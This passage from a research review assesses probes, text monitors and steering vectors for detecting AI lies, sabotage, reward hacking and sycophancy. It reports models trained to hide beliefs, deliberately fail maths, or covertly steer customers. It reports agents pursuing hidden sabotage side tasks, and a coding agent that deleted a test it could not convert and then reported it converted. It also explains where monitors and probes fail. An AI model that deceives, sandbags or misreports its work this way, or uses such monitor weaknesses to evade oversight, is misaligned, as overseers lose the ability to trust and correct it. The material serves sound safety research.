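This training could still have taught the model only to recite the belief in its reasoning, so the researchers tried tasks where the belief would matter without being mentioned, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, which requires a masculine or feminine ending. On such tasks, the gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles.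 An earlier organism, which other researchers had trained to believe the user was female, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

For comparison, the researchers also prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, and kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested four detectors:

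- Apollo's probe.
- The follow-up probe, applied after asking the model whether it has just lied.
- A classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the answer and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the answer and the model's written reasoning but not the system prompt.

They fitted the first three separately for each model, including each model organism, on standard constructed examples. The medians fell sharply when the lies came from training.

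| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of this collapse is due to the thresholds. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat answers. Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which means that it still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold barely separated them. A better threshold would recover some accuracy, but choosing one would require labelled lies, or at least honest answers, from the organism itself. Even then, a probe that ranks a lie above an honest answer only three times in four would make many mistakes.

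Two of the detectors failed on a new kind of lie even without fine-tuning. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt about the user's gender, Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions were already at chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. The follow-up probe reached 0.85 on these prompted versions, so its decline on the trained organisms probably comes from the fine-tuning.

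The judge did much better on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the experiment favoured it. The researchers had removed every training response whose reasoning didn't reveal the hidden belief, so the organisms learned to write down what they were concealing, and the judge read it. The researchers also didn't ask the models to keep signs of deception out of their reasoning. The judge loses this advantage when a model writes no reasoning. On prompted lies, it scored only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.84 for Apollo's probe.

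On prompted lies, all four detectors performed better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between detector performance and general capability. The researchers did not test whether this holds for trained lies, and the sharp drop in detector performance on the model organisms is a reason for caution.

The probes lost most of their accuracy even though nobody had trained these model organisms to evade them. The results therefore don't show how much such training would further weaken a probe. The organisms may also differ from models that learn to lie in ordinary training. They learned from transcripts of a prompted model, so their lying is probably closer to prompted lying.

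### The circularity of verifying beliefs

To measure how often a detector catches lies, a tester needs answers known to be lies, which requires showing that the model believes the opposite of what it said. But any method that can show this is already a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues point out that testers can therefore use only lies that some method detects in at least some setting. This excludes lies that no existing method can detect, which may be the most important to catch.

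The method used to verify a model's beliefs also biases the comparison between detectors. Verifying beliefs through written reasoning favours a judge that reads reasoning, as in Cooney and colleagues' own experiment, while verifying them through activations would presumably favour probes. Researchers could instead rely on how the model acquired a belief, such as learning a well-known fact in its original training, but this assumes that later training or the prompt didn't change the belief. Cooney and colleagues suggest that requiring several kinds of evidence might select lies that are easier to detect by other methods too, though the size of any such effect is unknown.

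Smith and colleagues see a related problem with labels taken from written reasoning. If a model deceives without writing about it, the tester will label the answer honest. A probe that detects only explicit writing about deception could then get a perfect score. Such labels are sound for models that must reason in words to carry out a complicated deception, but more capable models may need to write less down.

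The translation task partly avoids this circularity because the evidence for the belief comes from a different conversation from the lie, so a detector that sees only the denial cannot use that evidence directly. This works only if the model holds the same belief in both conversations, and Smith and colleagues doubt that it always does. Studying agents that take actions would help, because an agent's actions can contradict its claims in the same episode.

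How much the circularity matters depends on how the detector is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that a detector gives auditors one useful clue among several, from a strong hope, that it supports confident claims about what a model believes. To test the weak hope, a tester can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and measure whether the detector helps auditors find it, without having to catch a failure in ordinary use or prove what the model believes. The strong hope requires both a much more accurate detector and some way to verify beliefs, and Cooney and colleagues judge it out of reach for now.

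### Deception without false statements

A probe could pass all the tests described so far and still miss deception that contains no lie. von Klinski and colleagues note that developers sometimes present a probe as a deception detector when its training examples in effect teach it to detect lies. The American perjury case *Bronston v. United States* illustrates the difference. Asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

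*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested how probes handle answers that are misleading but not false. Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and a misleading one of this kind. For a question about what industry Broadcom works in, the misleading answer was that it originally made LEDs. When asked for the misleading answer and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B picked it for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama 3.1 8B for 67, and Mistral 7B for 22. Because the models chose from a list, this shows that Gemma and Llama can recognise a misleading truth on request, but it doesn't show whether they would invent one.

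Berger then fitted two versions of each probe on about 6,200 other statements, half true and half false. One version used the bare statements, and the other used each statement as the answer to a question in a short dialogue. The table gives the percentage of answers that each probe flagged.

| Model | Training text | Misleading truths flagged | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
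| Llama 3.1 8B | Bare statements | 54 | 84 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 74 | 84 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bare statements | 47 | 84 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 64 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | Bare statements | 57 | 79 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 82 | 65 | 19 |

The probes fitted on bare statements caught far fewer misleading truths than lies. Fitting probes on dialogues narrowed the gap and reduced false alarms, even though the training data contained no misleading truths. Berger suggests the dialogue probes may have detected a representation of deceptiveness as well as falsehood.

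The probes may equally have learned to recognise answers that don't fit the question. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippopotamuses eat was an irrelevant fact about what most African predators hunt. Mistral's dialogue probe flagged the misleading truths more often than the lies, which is easier to explain if it detected irrelevance than if it detected falsehood. A set of harmless, off-topic answers could have distinguished between the two explanations, but each question had only the three kinds of answer.

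Berger criticizes Smith and colleagues' suggestion that a detector of known falsehoods could catch all strategic deception. They acknowledge that such a detector would miss more cases, and they propose asking the model follow-up questions. If the examiner had asked Bronston whether he had ever held a personal account, Bronston would have had to lie, confess or visibly evade the question. Follow-up questions make a lie detector more useful, but someone must first notice that the original answer left something out. Berger proposes instead to compare what a model represents as true with what it represents the listener as believing. In principle, this would detect both lies and misleading truths, but he didn't build such a probe.

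*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on three kinds of deceptive behaviour in software agents: falsification, concealment and equivocation. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the episodes containing falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. A combined detector for all three kinds had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% threshold. Most of the positive examples were falsification, so there is less evidence about the other two kinds.

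The agent in these episodes was Gemini, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that the researchers ran on Gemini's transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to anything Gemini computed but didn't write down. It could detect only what GLM-4.7-Flash represented while reading the transcript, and a monitor given only the transcript might have noticed the same things.

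## When a probe adds something to reading the model's text

A *text monitor* is a person or a second model that judges a model only by its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Unlike a probe, it needs no access to the model's internals and can point to the line it found suspicious. A probe is worth adding only if it catches failures that the text monitor misses, or catches the same failures more cheaply.

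A reader who has the whole record can easily see many failures. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a software agent that had to update a set of tests. It failed to convert one, deleted it, and then listed the tests as converted. The deletion appears in the agent's reasoning and would also appear in a record of the changed files. The summary alone could fool a user, but giving the monitor the rest of the transcript would solve this. A judge that read the written reasoning also outperformed every probe on the models trained to lie in Cooney and colleagues' study, partly because the researchers had selected lies that showed up in that reasoning. Text monitors have weaknesses too. The language models that Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned to spot lies did poorly on new kinds of lies.

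### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Reading a model's reasoning works only while the model writes down what matters. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards monitoring activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but now favours research that it expects to affect safety immediately or within about 18 months. Some of this research is forensic. After an agent has attacked a real system, investigators want to know why it did so, and the transcript may not contain the answer.

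Because models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, a transcript that shows no misconduct is weaker evidence of good conduct than it used to be. This ability doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hiding anything. Whether probes can provide the missing evidence is an open question.

### Using a lie detector to monitor actions

The research organisation FAR.AI tested this in *Telling FIBS*. Its training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half the transcripts contain a falsehood. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict either a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a tool the model used. A transcript's label therefore doesn't depend on which model reads it, and researchers can reuse the set on any competent model without first collecting examples of that model lying.

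About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added. The assistant gives an answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies yes or no. The reply is a lie if it misreports whether the first answer was true, so neither the reply nor the first answer predicts the label by itself. Models wrote another 18% in deception games, under pressure to lie, or at the end of a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. Based on a check by Claude Fable 5, about 0.7% of the labels are wrong. But the set is largely artificial. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include reasoning, and almost all of the text is off-policy for the probed models.

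The follow-up question also lets a lie detector monitor what an agent does. After each command that the agent runs, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then run the probe on two scripted replies and score the step as

(probe's score for "No") − (probe's score for "Yes").

If the agent has just done something illicit, "No" is the lie, and the probe might score it 0.8 and the other reply 0.1, a difference of 0.7. In a harmless step whose context raises the probe's scores for any reply, the scores might be 0.7 and 0.8, a difference of −0.1. The subtraction removes the increase that both replies share.

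The researchers compared four probes. The simplest averages linear probes from six layers and has about 25,000 weights for Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters. The largest, the axial probe, is a small transformer with about 7 million weights that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. A third, EFC, uses the average activations over those tokens and how the activations vary together.

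### Probes against monitors that see only actions

The tests gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. They used 700 runs from the SHADE-Arena collection and 3,140 from BashArena. A judge model marked the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as bad, and all other steps, including those in honest runs, counted as good. The text monitors read the transcript up to each step and rated its suspiciousness from 0 to 100, without access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt.

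On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. On BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was much wider at a threshold that flagged 1% of good steps, where the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor run on Kimi K3, another large open model. On each of the three largest agents, the best probe caught more bad steps than any text monitor in the comparison.

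These results probably make the probes look somewhat better than they are. The researchers withheld the agents' reasoning from the text monitors because they anticipated models whose reasoning is no longer informative, so the comparison doesn't show that a probe beats a monitor with access to that reasoning. The agents had also been instructed to pursue the side task, and their activations could carry traces of that instruction, which the text monitors weren't given. Counting the early steps of the same runs as good behavior partly guards against this, because the instruction is present there too. But an agent that misbehaves without being instructed to would have no such traces for a probe to detect.

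The results also depended on which monitors the probes were compared with. Monitors built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open ones because the providers blocked many of the requests, so their ability was largely untested. Taking the best of four probes for each agent also gives the probes an advantage over a monitor that gets one attempt. By AUROC on SHADE-Arena, probes did better than the monitors on only two of the three largest agents.

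Probes did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Rewording the follow-up question shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion or more. On most of the larger models, the simple linear probes scored within 0.05 of the elaborate ones. Kimi K3 was the exception, where the axial and EFC probes reached 0.98 and the linear ones reached 0.89.

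False alarms are a more serious obstacle to using these probes. In BashArena, the probes raised too many on long runs until the researchers used a more specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" But a developer doesn't always know what to ask about. Scoring every step also makes a false alarm more likely in a long honest run, because any step can trigger one.

Detection was still improving at the full size of the training set, which suggests that more data would help. FAR.AI's follow-up, *SynthDeception* (2026), supplies realistic scenarios in which agents work in several domains, which FIBS mostly lacks. It tests how well probes trained on these scenarios detect deception and sabotage, and also runs the FIBS probes on the same scenarios with models of increasing size. The scenarios can address the narrowness of FIBS, but because they are fully synthetic, they can't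 establish how well a probe would detect misconduct that nobody staged.

### Lies that the text cannot reveal

If two models deny having a hidden goal in the same words and only one of them has it, a reader can't tell from the denials alone which is lying. *Telling FIBS* tested whether a probe can, using eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them made by Cooney and colleagues. The axial probe, fitted on FIBS, separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It reached 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the model that deliberately fails mathematics questions.

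These figures are better than those Cooney's team obtained with earlier probes, but the tests differ. The FAR.AI researchers kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged. Their test therefore excluded lies that can't be detected in the reasoning, which is where a probe would be most useful.

The eighth model shows how a probe can be right about a model's belief and still mislead an auditor. When the system prompt describes the user as a business customer, this model steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. It behaves normally for users on the free tier. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers. When a free-tier user asked about the same goal, it flagged 2% of denials, no more than its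 false alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it is serving free-tier users. If so, the probe has no lie to detect there, and an auditor who asks as a free-tier user will get a low score even though the model still steers business customers.

In another test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled the answers just by reading them, and the researchers dropped those it was unsure about. A text monitor with the right knowledge could therefore have caught these falsehoods. The probes are useful to someone whose only monitors are censored in the same way.

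A cheaper method sometimes did as well as the probes. It asks the model whether it was truthful and, without waiting for a reply, computes

log p(reply that admits the lie) − log p(reply that denies it).

A model that is likely to deny having lied may still give an admission a higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer. Used as a score, this probability had a median AUROC of 0.913 on the eight models with hidden goals, against 0.908 for the axial probe. Both were close to perfect on most models in a third test, which used a hint to push models off multiple-choice answers they had given consistently. The activations did add something in the sabotage tests, where the best probe caught more bad steps than this score did at the 1% threshold.

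### Probes for reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing what the developer wanted, for instance by copying an answer key. It doesn't have to involve a lie, so a probe for falsehood may not be the right tool. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes made to detect reward hacking. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

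The researchers found a direction from the difference of means over simple synthetic examples of code, so they didn't need to catch an agent cheating first. To learn what the direction represents, they looked for the internet text that scored highest on it. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test, and another was about a program that hid information in its images to cheat. These passages are decent evidence that the direction relates to gaming a measure. They also suggest that a probe could raise false alarms, since an honest agent may read about cheating or repair a test that others could exploit.

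Goodfire reports that the probes catch hacks which language models reading the agents' reasoning miss, and that they work well beyond their training examples. How useful this is depends on how many honest runs the probes also flag. On three benchmarks, three leading open models hacked in 50 to 96% of runs, under a broad definition of hacking that includes reproducing a memorised solution. Where hacking is rare, a much larger share of the same probe's alarms would be false.

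The cost argument is stronger. Agents produce far too much text for people to review, and Goodfire considers having a second language model read all of it slow and prohibitively expensive. One recent investigation at Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts. A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, so it can run while the agent works. Goodfire proposes to pause suspicious runs and repair the tasks that invite cheating, but no one has yet shown that this reduces cheating.

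### Combining a probe with a text monitor

A developer can keep most of the saving by running the probe on everything and the text monitor only on what the probe flags. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted this arrangement to detect misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The evidence of misuse is in the text, so the text monitor can confirm it.

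The case is different when some failures don't show in the text. Suppose that a careful reader could recognise 70 of 100 bad answers, and the other 30 look innocent. A text monitor catches 90% of the recognisable answers and none of the innocent-looking ones, while a probe catches 60% of each group. The monitor and the probe each flag 1% of honest answers, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Visible failures caught (of 70) | Hidden failures caught (of 30) | Honest answers flagged |
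|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor alone | 63 | 0 | 1% |
| Probe alone | 42 | 18 | 1% |
| Probe first, text monitor confirms | 38 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Either one can raise an alarm | 67 | 18 | 2% |

When a text monitor reviews the probe's alarms, every failure that doesn't show in the text is missed, because the monitor dismisses the probe's correct alarms about it. Lowering the probe's threshold would recover visible failures but none of the hidden ones. To catch failures that only the probe detects, the developer has to let the probe raise an alarm without the text monitor's agreement, then follow up with something other than another reading of the text, such as questioning the model or testing its claims.

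### Deciding whether to add a probe

| Consideration | A text monitor is probably enough | A probe is worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | The model is available only through a service that returns text | The developer runs the model and can record its activations |
| Cost per answer | Answers are few, or important enough to justify a full reading | A second model can't affordably read them all |
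| Visibility of the failure | The transcript, the files or an answer key would expose it | An honest and a dishonest answer would read the same |
| Tolerance for false alarms | An alarm blocks a user or stops important work | An alarm leads only to a closer check |

The most important consideration is whether the failure shows in the model's text. If it does, and the developer can afford to have all the text read, a probe adds little. Even if the failure is hidden, a lie detector may miss it because, as Anthropic points out, such detectors score only assertions.

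If the interface gives the probabilities of possible replies, the developer should try the self-report score first, because it needs no training data. To test whether a probe improves on it, the developer can plant failures in realistic tasks, set every detector to the same false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and count the failures that only the probe catches.

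## Steering a model away from sycophancy

A probe can only flag an answer, whereas steering tries to change it. Steering works on a finished model, so the developer doesn't need to know which stage of training made the model sycophantic. This is useful because preference ratings may be a smaller part of the cause than researchers usually assume. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models had learned to imitate written answers and already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterwards. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons.

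### Building and testing a steering vector

The usual method is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses multiple-choice questions in which a user describes themselves, states an opinion and asks the model to choose between A and B. Each question appears twice, once ending with the letter that matches the user's opinion (labelled agreeing) and once with the other letter (labelled disagreeing). Yang and colleagues used 450 such questions. The two copies differ only in their last token, so the method subtracts the mean activation of the disagreeing copies at that token from the mean activation of the agreeing ones. The resulting vector points towards agreement, provided that the agreeing letter is A about as often as B.

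As the model runs, steering changes the activation h at the chosen layer to h + αv, where v is the vector scaled to length 1. A negative α pushes away from sycophancy. The builder has to choose the layer, which tokens to steer, and α. Kelkar and colleagues steered every token at a layer about halfway through each model. They tried strengths of up to 5,000 on Gemma 2 27B but only up to 500 on Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are much smaller, so a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the model's activations. They chose the strength on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with several random splits, so 12 to 15% of the test questions had also been used for tuning in another split.

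Steering a model too strongly breaks it, and the damage can be mistaken for a reduction in sycophancy. At a strength of 500, one of the vectors from Kelkar's team made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth". A model that picks one of two answers at random agrees with the user half the time. Qwen normally agreed on 84% of the questions, so random answers would look like a 34-point drop in sycophancy. The team therefore flagged settings at which the agreement rate fell to about 50%. They also showed each question with the options in both orders, because Gemma had a 93% bias towards option A.

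The test also needs users who are right. Write r for the share of users who are right, S for the drop in agreement with wrong users, and L for the drop in agreement with right ones. Steering reduces the total number of errors only if

(1 − r) × S > r × L.

Suppose steering cuts agreement with wrong users by 40 percentage points and agreement with right users by only 5. If 90% of users are right, then in every 100 conversations steering prevents 4 sycophantic answers and spoils 4.5 good ones. A developer may still accept this if sycophantic errors do more harm, but one who measures only agreement with wrong users won't see the spoiled answers.

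In early work on steering, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that its effect varied greatly between inputs and often failed to carry over to unfamiliar prompts, according to Buchan's *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026). It is sensible to check that a vector can both raise and lower sycophancy. Yang and colleagues did this and found a steerable direction in all three of their models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

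### Steering through attention heads

The location of steering within a model may matter more than its strength. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Genadi and colleagues trained probes to detect sycophancy at all three locations in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, using questions about common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. On Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best feed-forward probe 97.3%. Only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave accurate probes.

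The researchers then steered the models along the probes' directions. The table shows, in percent, how often the models abandoned a correct answer after the user expressed doubt and how often their second answer was right.

| Intervention | Gemma: gave in | Llama: gave in | Gemma: second answer right | Llama: second answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
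| Random direction in the heads | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 | 46.9 | 39.0 |
| Probe direction in the feed-forward blocks | 43.9 | 44.4 | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| Probe direction in the heads | 34.4 | 25.0 | 53.6 | 49.3 |

On Llama, steering the attention heads halved the rate of giving in, while steering at the other two places did no better than steering in a random direction. The evidence from Gemma is much weaker. If the test set had 164 questions, which fits the percentages, Gemma gave in on 35 of 86 questions without steering and 31 of 90 with it.

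The same figures suggest that steering the heads did not stop the models from correcting their mistakes. Second-answer accuracy counts correct answers that a model kept and wrong ones that it corrected after the user objected. Subtracting the kept answers leaves about 19 of 78 wrong answers that Gemma corrected without steering and 29 of 74 with it. For Llama, the counts are about 20 of 79 and 18 of 80. But the user in this test never states a true belief, so the result does not show whether steering makes a model less likely to agree with a user who is right.

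The effect was weaker on other questions. On a sample from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the rate of giving in fell from 52.0% to 44.4% for Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% for Llama. On the science questions of the ARC benchmark, it fell from 52.4% to 51.5% for Gemma and from 53.4% to 46.7% for Llama. The system prompt alone did slightly better than steering for Llama on MMLU, at 58.3%.

Genadi and colleagues found that the 32 attention heads with the most accurate probes focused on the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole conversation. Steering the first group may therefore stop the objection from influencing the second answer. A probe in the residual stream could detect that influence after it has taken effect. The probe would then be accurate, but the residual stream would be a poor place to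 intervene. Steering more feed-forward layers didn't help either. Steering four of them lowered Llama's accuracy on its first answers, before any objection, from 51.8% to 41.5%.

### Losing agreement with true statements

A vector made from agreeing and disagreeing answers may simply make a model disagreeable. Buchan tests for this by having users take both sides of each topic in separate conversations. One user thinks the Earth is flat, another thinks it is round, and each asks whether the model agrees. If steering reduces sycophantic agreement, there are three possible explanations:

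- The vector targets deference to the user. Agreement with true statements should then stay where it was.
- The vector pushes every answer towards "no". Sycophantic and factual agreement should then fall equally.
- The vector pushes every answer towards "no", but some kinds of agreement resist it. Both should then fall, by different amounts.

The comparison is fair only between statements the model agrees with about equally often before steering, because agreement that starts higher can fall further.

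Buchan ran the test on Llama 3 8B with 25 topics. He counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, most of them matters of taste such as cats versus dogs. Testing both sides avoids mistaking a stable preference for sycophancy. When a user ranked books above movies, for instance, Llama endorsed the view in 90% of its replies, but it rejected the opposite ranking about as often, so it seems to consistently prefer books.

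The steering vector was the average layer 8 activation before a "no" minus the average before a "yes". At a strength that left the replies coherent, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89% from a starting level of 93%. Agreement with true statements about settled facts fell by 14% from a starting level of 96%, and by 20% when Buchan included true statements that the model had endorsed less often. The steered model was less willing to affirm that the Earth is round or that the Moon landing was real. The vector therefore affects more than deference, but it is not a uniform push towards "no", because agreement fell much further on the sycophantic topics than on settled facts despite similar starting levels.

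The gap was also predictable. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the model's two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. This number correlated at 0.88 with the effect of steering, and at 0.84 on 12 new topics. Before building anything, a developer could use it to estimate which topics steering will affect most.

Llama 3 8B represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, their main directions of variation had a similarity of 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random halves of the same data. But Buchan's steering vector overlapped about equally with both. This is probably partly because he pooled all agreement into one group when he built the vector, so the subtraction did not separate flattery from agreement with a fact. Subtracting genuine agreement from sycophantic agreement would target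 the difference directly. Vennemeyer and colleagues' work on Qwen3-30B suggests this could be difficult. In that model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers and separated only later, but steering in Buchan's model worked best at layer 8 and hardly at all at layer 24.

Buchan suggests two reasons why the vector does not separate factual agreement from sycophantic agreement. Individual attention heads may keep the two apart, but the distinction may blur once their outputs enter the residual stream. Alternatively, the two may become distinct only as the model writes its reply. Steering individual heads could show which explanation is right, because it should leave factual agreement intact under the first but not the second.

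The benefit of steering in this experiment is harder to judge than the harm. Most of the sycophantic topics had no right answer, and the model already rejected the false factual claims more than 94% of the time, so there was almost no factual sycophancy to remove. The flattery also depended on a prompt that told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed on only 5% of the sycophantic topics without any steering. Under that prompt, steering at half the original strength cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, so leaving the vector on all the time would do the most harm in settings where the model is rarely sycophantic.

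Other models may lose less accuracy when steered. Qwen stayed correct on all 16 of Kelkar and colleagues' factual claims when steered with their targeted vector, but the vector also reduced sycophancy much less than Buchan's method did. On Mistral 7B, Buchan's method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, which is too small a drop to test whether the method preserves accuracy.

Steering may also weaken a model's safety training. Buchan cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found that steering vectors for seemingly harmless traits, including sycophancy, changed how often attempts to get around that training succeeded. The size of the change depended on how much the vector overlapped with the direction for refusing requests.

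### Thirty reductions and two missing directions

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, reported the most consistent reduction in sycophancy. They gave five 8-billion-parameter models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and a fictitious expert's endorsement of a wrong option. They used six prompt layouts, some with two experts, and sycophancy fell in all 30 combinations of model and layout. In the strongest case, it fell from 96.1% to 25.1%.

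The researchers built the steering vector from up to 50 prompts on which the model had given in. For each prompt, they estimated how much each token had pushed the model towards its answer, then ran the prompt again with the five most influential tokens blanked out. They subtracted the second run's activation at the last token from the first run's and averaged these differences across the prompts to get the vector. To steer the model, they added a multiple of the vector to the activation and scaled the result back to the activation's original length.

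With four options, a model that ignored both the question and the expert would still pick the expert's wrong answer about 25% of the time. The best results for four of the five models were between 24.3% and 25.3%. A model that ignored only the expert should pick that answer less often. If it answered 65% of the questions correctly and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options, it would match the expert about 12% of the time. Three combinations, across two models, also gave exactly the same result, 24.3%. Always answering with the same letter could produce this, because every combination used the same questions and the same wrong claims.

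The published formula makes this explanation more plausible. The vector represents the influence of the words that persuaded the model, so subtracting it should weaken that influence, but the formula adds it. Either the formula misdescribes the code, or sycophancy fell for some other reason, such as steering strong enough to overwhelm the question's effect on the model. The share of correct answers after steering would help settle this, but Nguyen and colleagues report only the sycophancy rate. They also chose the layer and strength that gave the lowest sycophancy rate on a subset of the evaluation questions, a method that can select a setting that breaks the model. Many combinations still had sycophancy rates well above 25% after steering, so a general collapse can't explain every result.

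Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then objected to the answers in one of four ways, such as expressing doubt, claiming expertise or sounding upset. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%. They then looked for a direction in the activation just before the second answer that separated cases where the model gave in from cases where it kept its answer.

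A first attempt on Qwen produced a direction with an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.53 on questions left out of the fitting. The attempt used only 52 conversations about 13 questions, and each activation had 1,536 numbers, enough to separate almost any two groups of that size. With several hundred conversations per model, the best held-out scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. Aamir and Bin Adil had set a minimum of 0.70 in advance, so they did not try steering. The same procedure reached an AUROC of 1.000 when detecting whether the user had objected at all, which shows that it could find a direction where a strong one existed.

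| | Nguyen and colleagues | Aamir and Bin Adil |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five with 8 billion parameters | Two with 1 to 1.5 billion |
| Pressure on the model | An expert endorses a wrong option before the model answers | A user objects afterwards and names no alternative |
| Source of the direction | Runs with and without the most influential words | Cases of giving in and holding firm on the same question |
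| Test | Drop in agreement, with settings chosen on some of the same questions | Prediction on held-out questions |

The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different things. Strong enough steering can change a model's answers whether or not the direction predicts anything. If a model is close to giving in on every question, a direction might also predict poorly which ones it will give in on, yet still change its answers to all of them when used for steering. Aamir and Bin Adil require a direction to predict before they steer with it. This is a good safeguard against false directions, but it could also rule out a useful one.

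The models in the null result are far smaller, which may explain some of the difference, but the kind of pressure may explain more. When an expert names option A, the model has a specific answer to copy, and a vector might only have to suppress the copying. When a user only expresses doubt, a model that gives in has no particular answer to copy. Aamir and Bin Adil also combined four kinds of objection that affected their models differently. Llama gave in more often to an upset user than to a simple "Are you sure?", while Qwen did the reverse. For any one question, the cases of giving in and holding firm always came from different objections. If different parts of the model handle those objections, this would blur the contrast between giving in and holding firm.

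The study by Genadi and colleagues is a closer comparison because its users also only expressed doubt. Their residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy, but their labelled examples include the model's reply, which often opens with an apology when the model gives in. If the probe had access to those words, its task was much easier than predicting the outcome before the reply began. In both studies, steering in the residual stream looks unpromising for this behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil did not test individual heads, but someone could do so with their procedure, which holds out whole questions, repeats the fit with shuffled labels, and checks that the method finds a direction known to exist. These steps add little work to a steering experiment.

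### Steering for honesty

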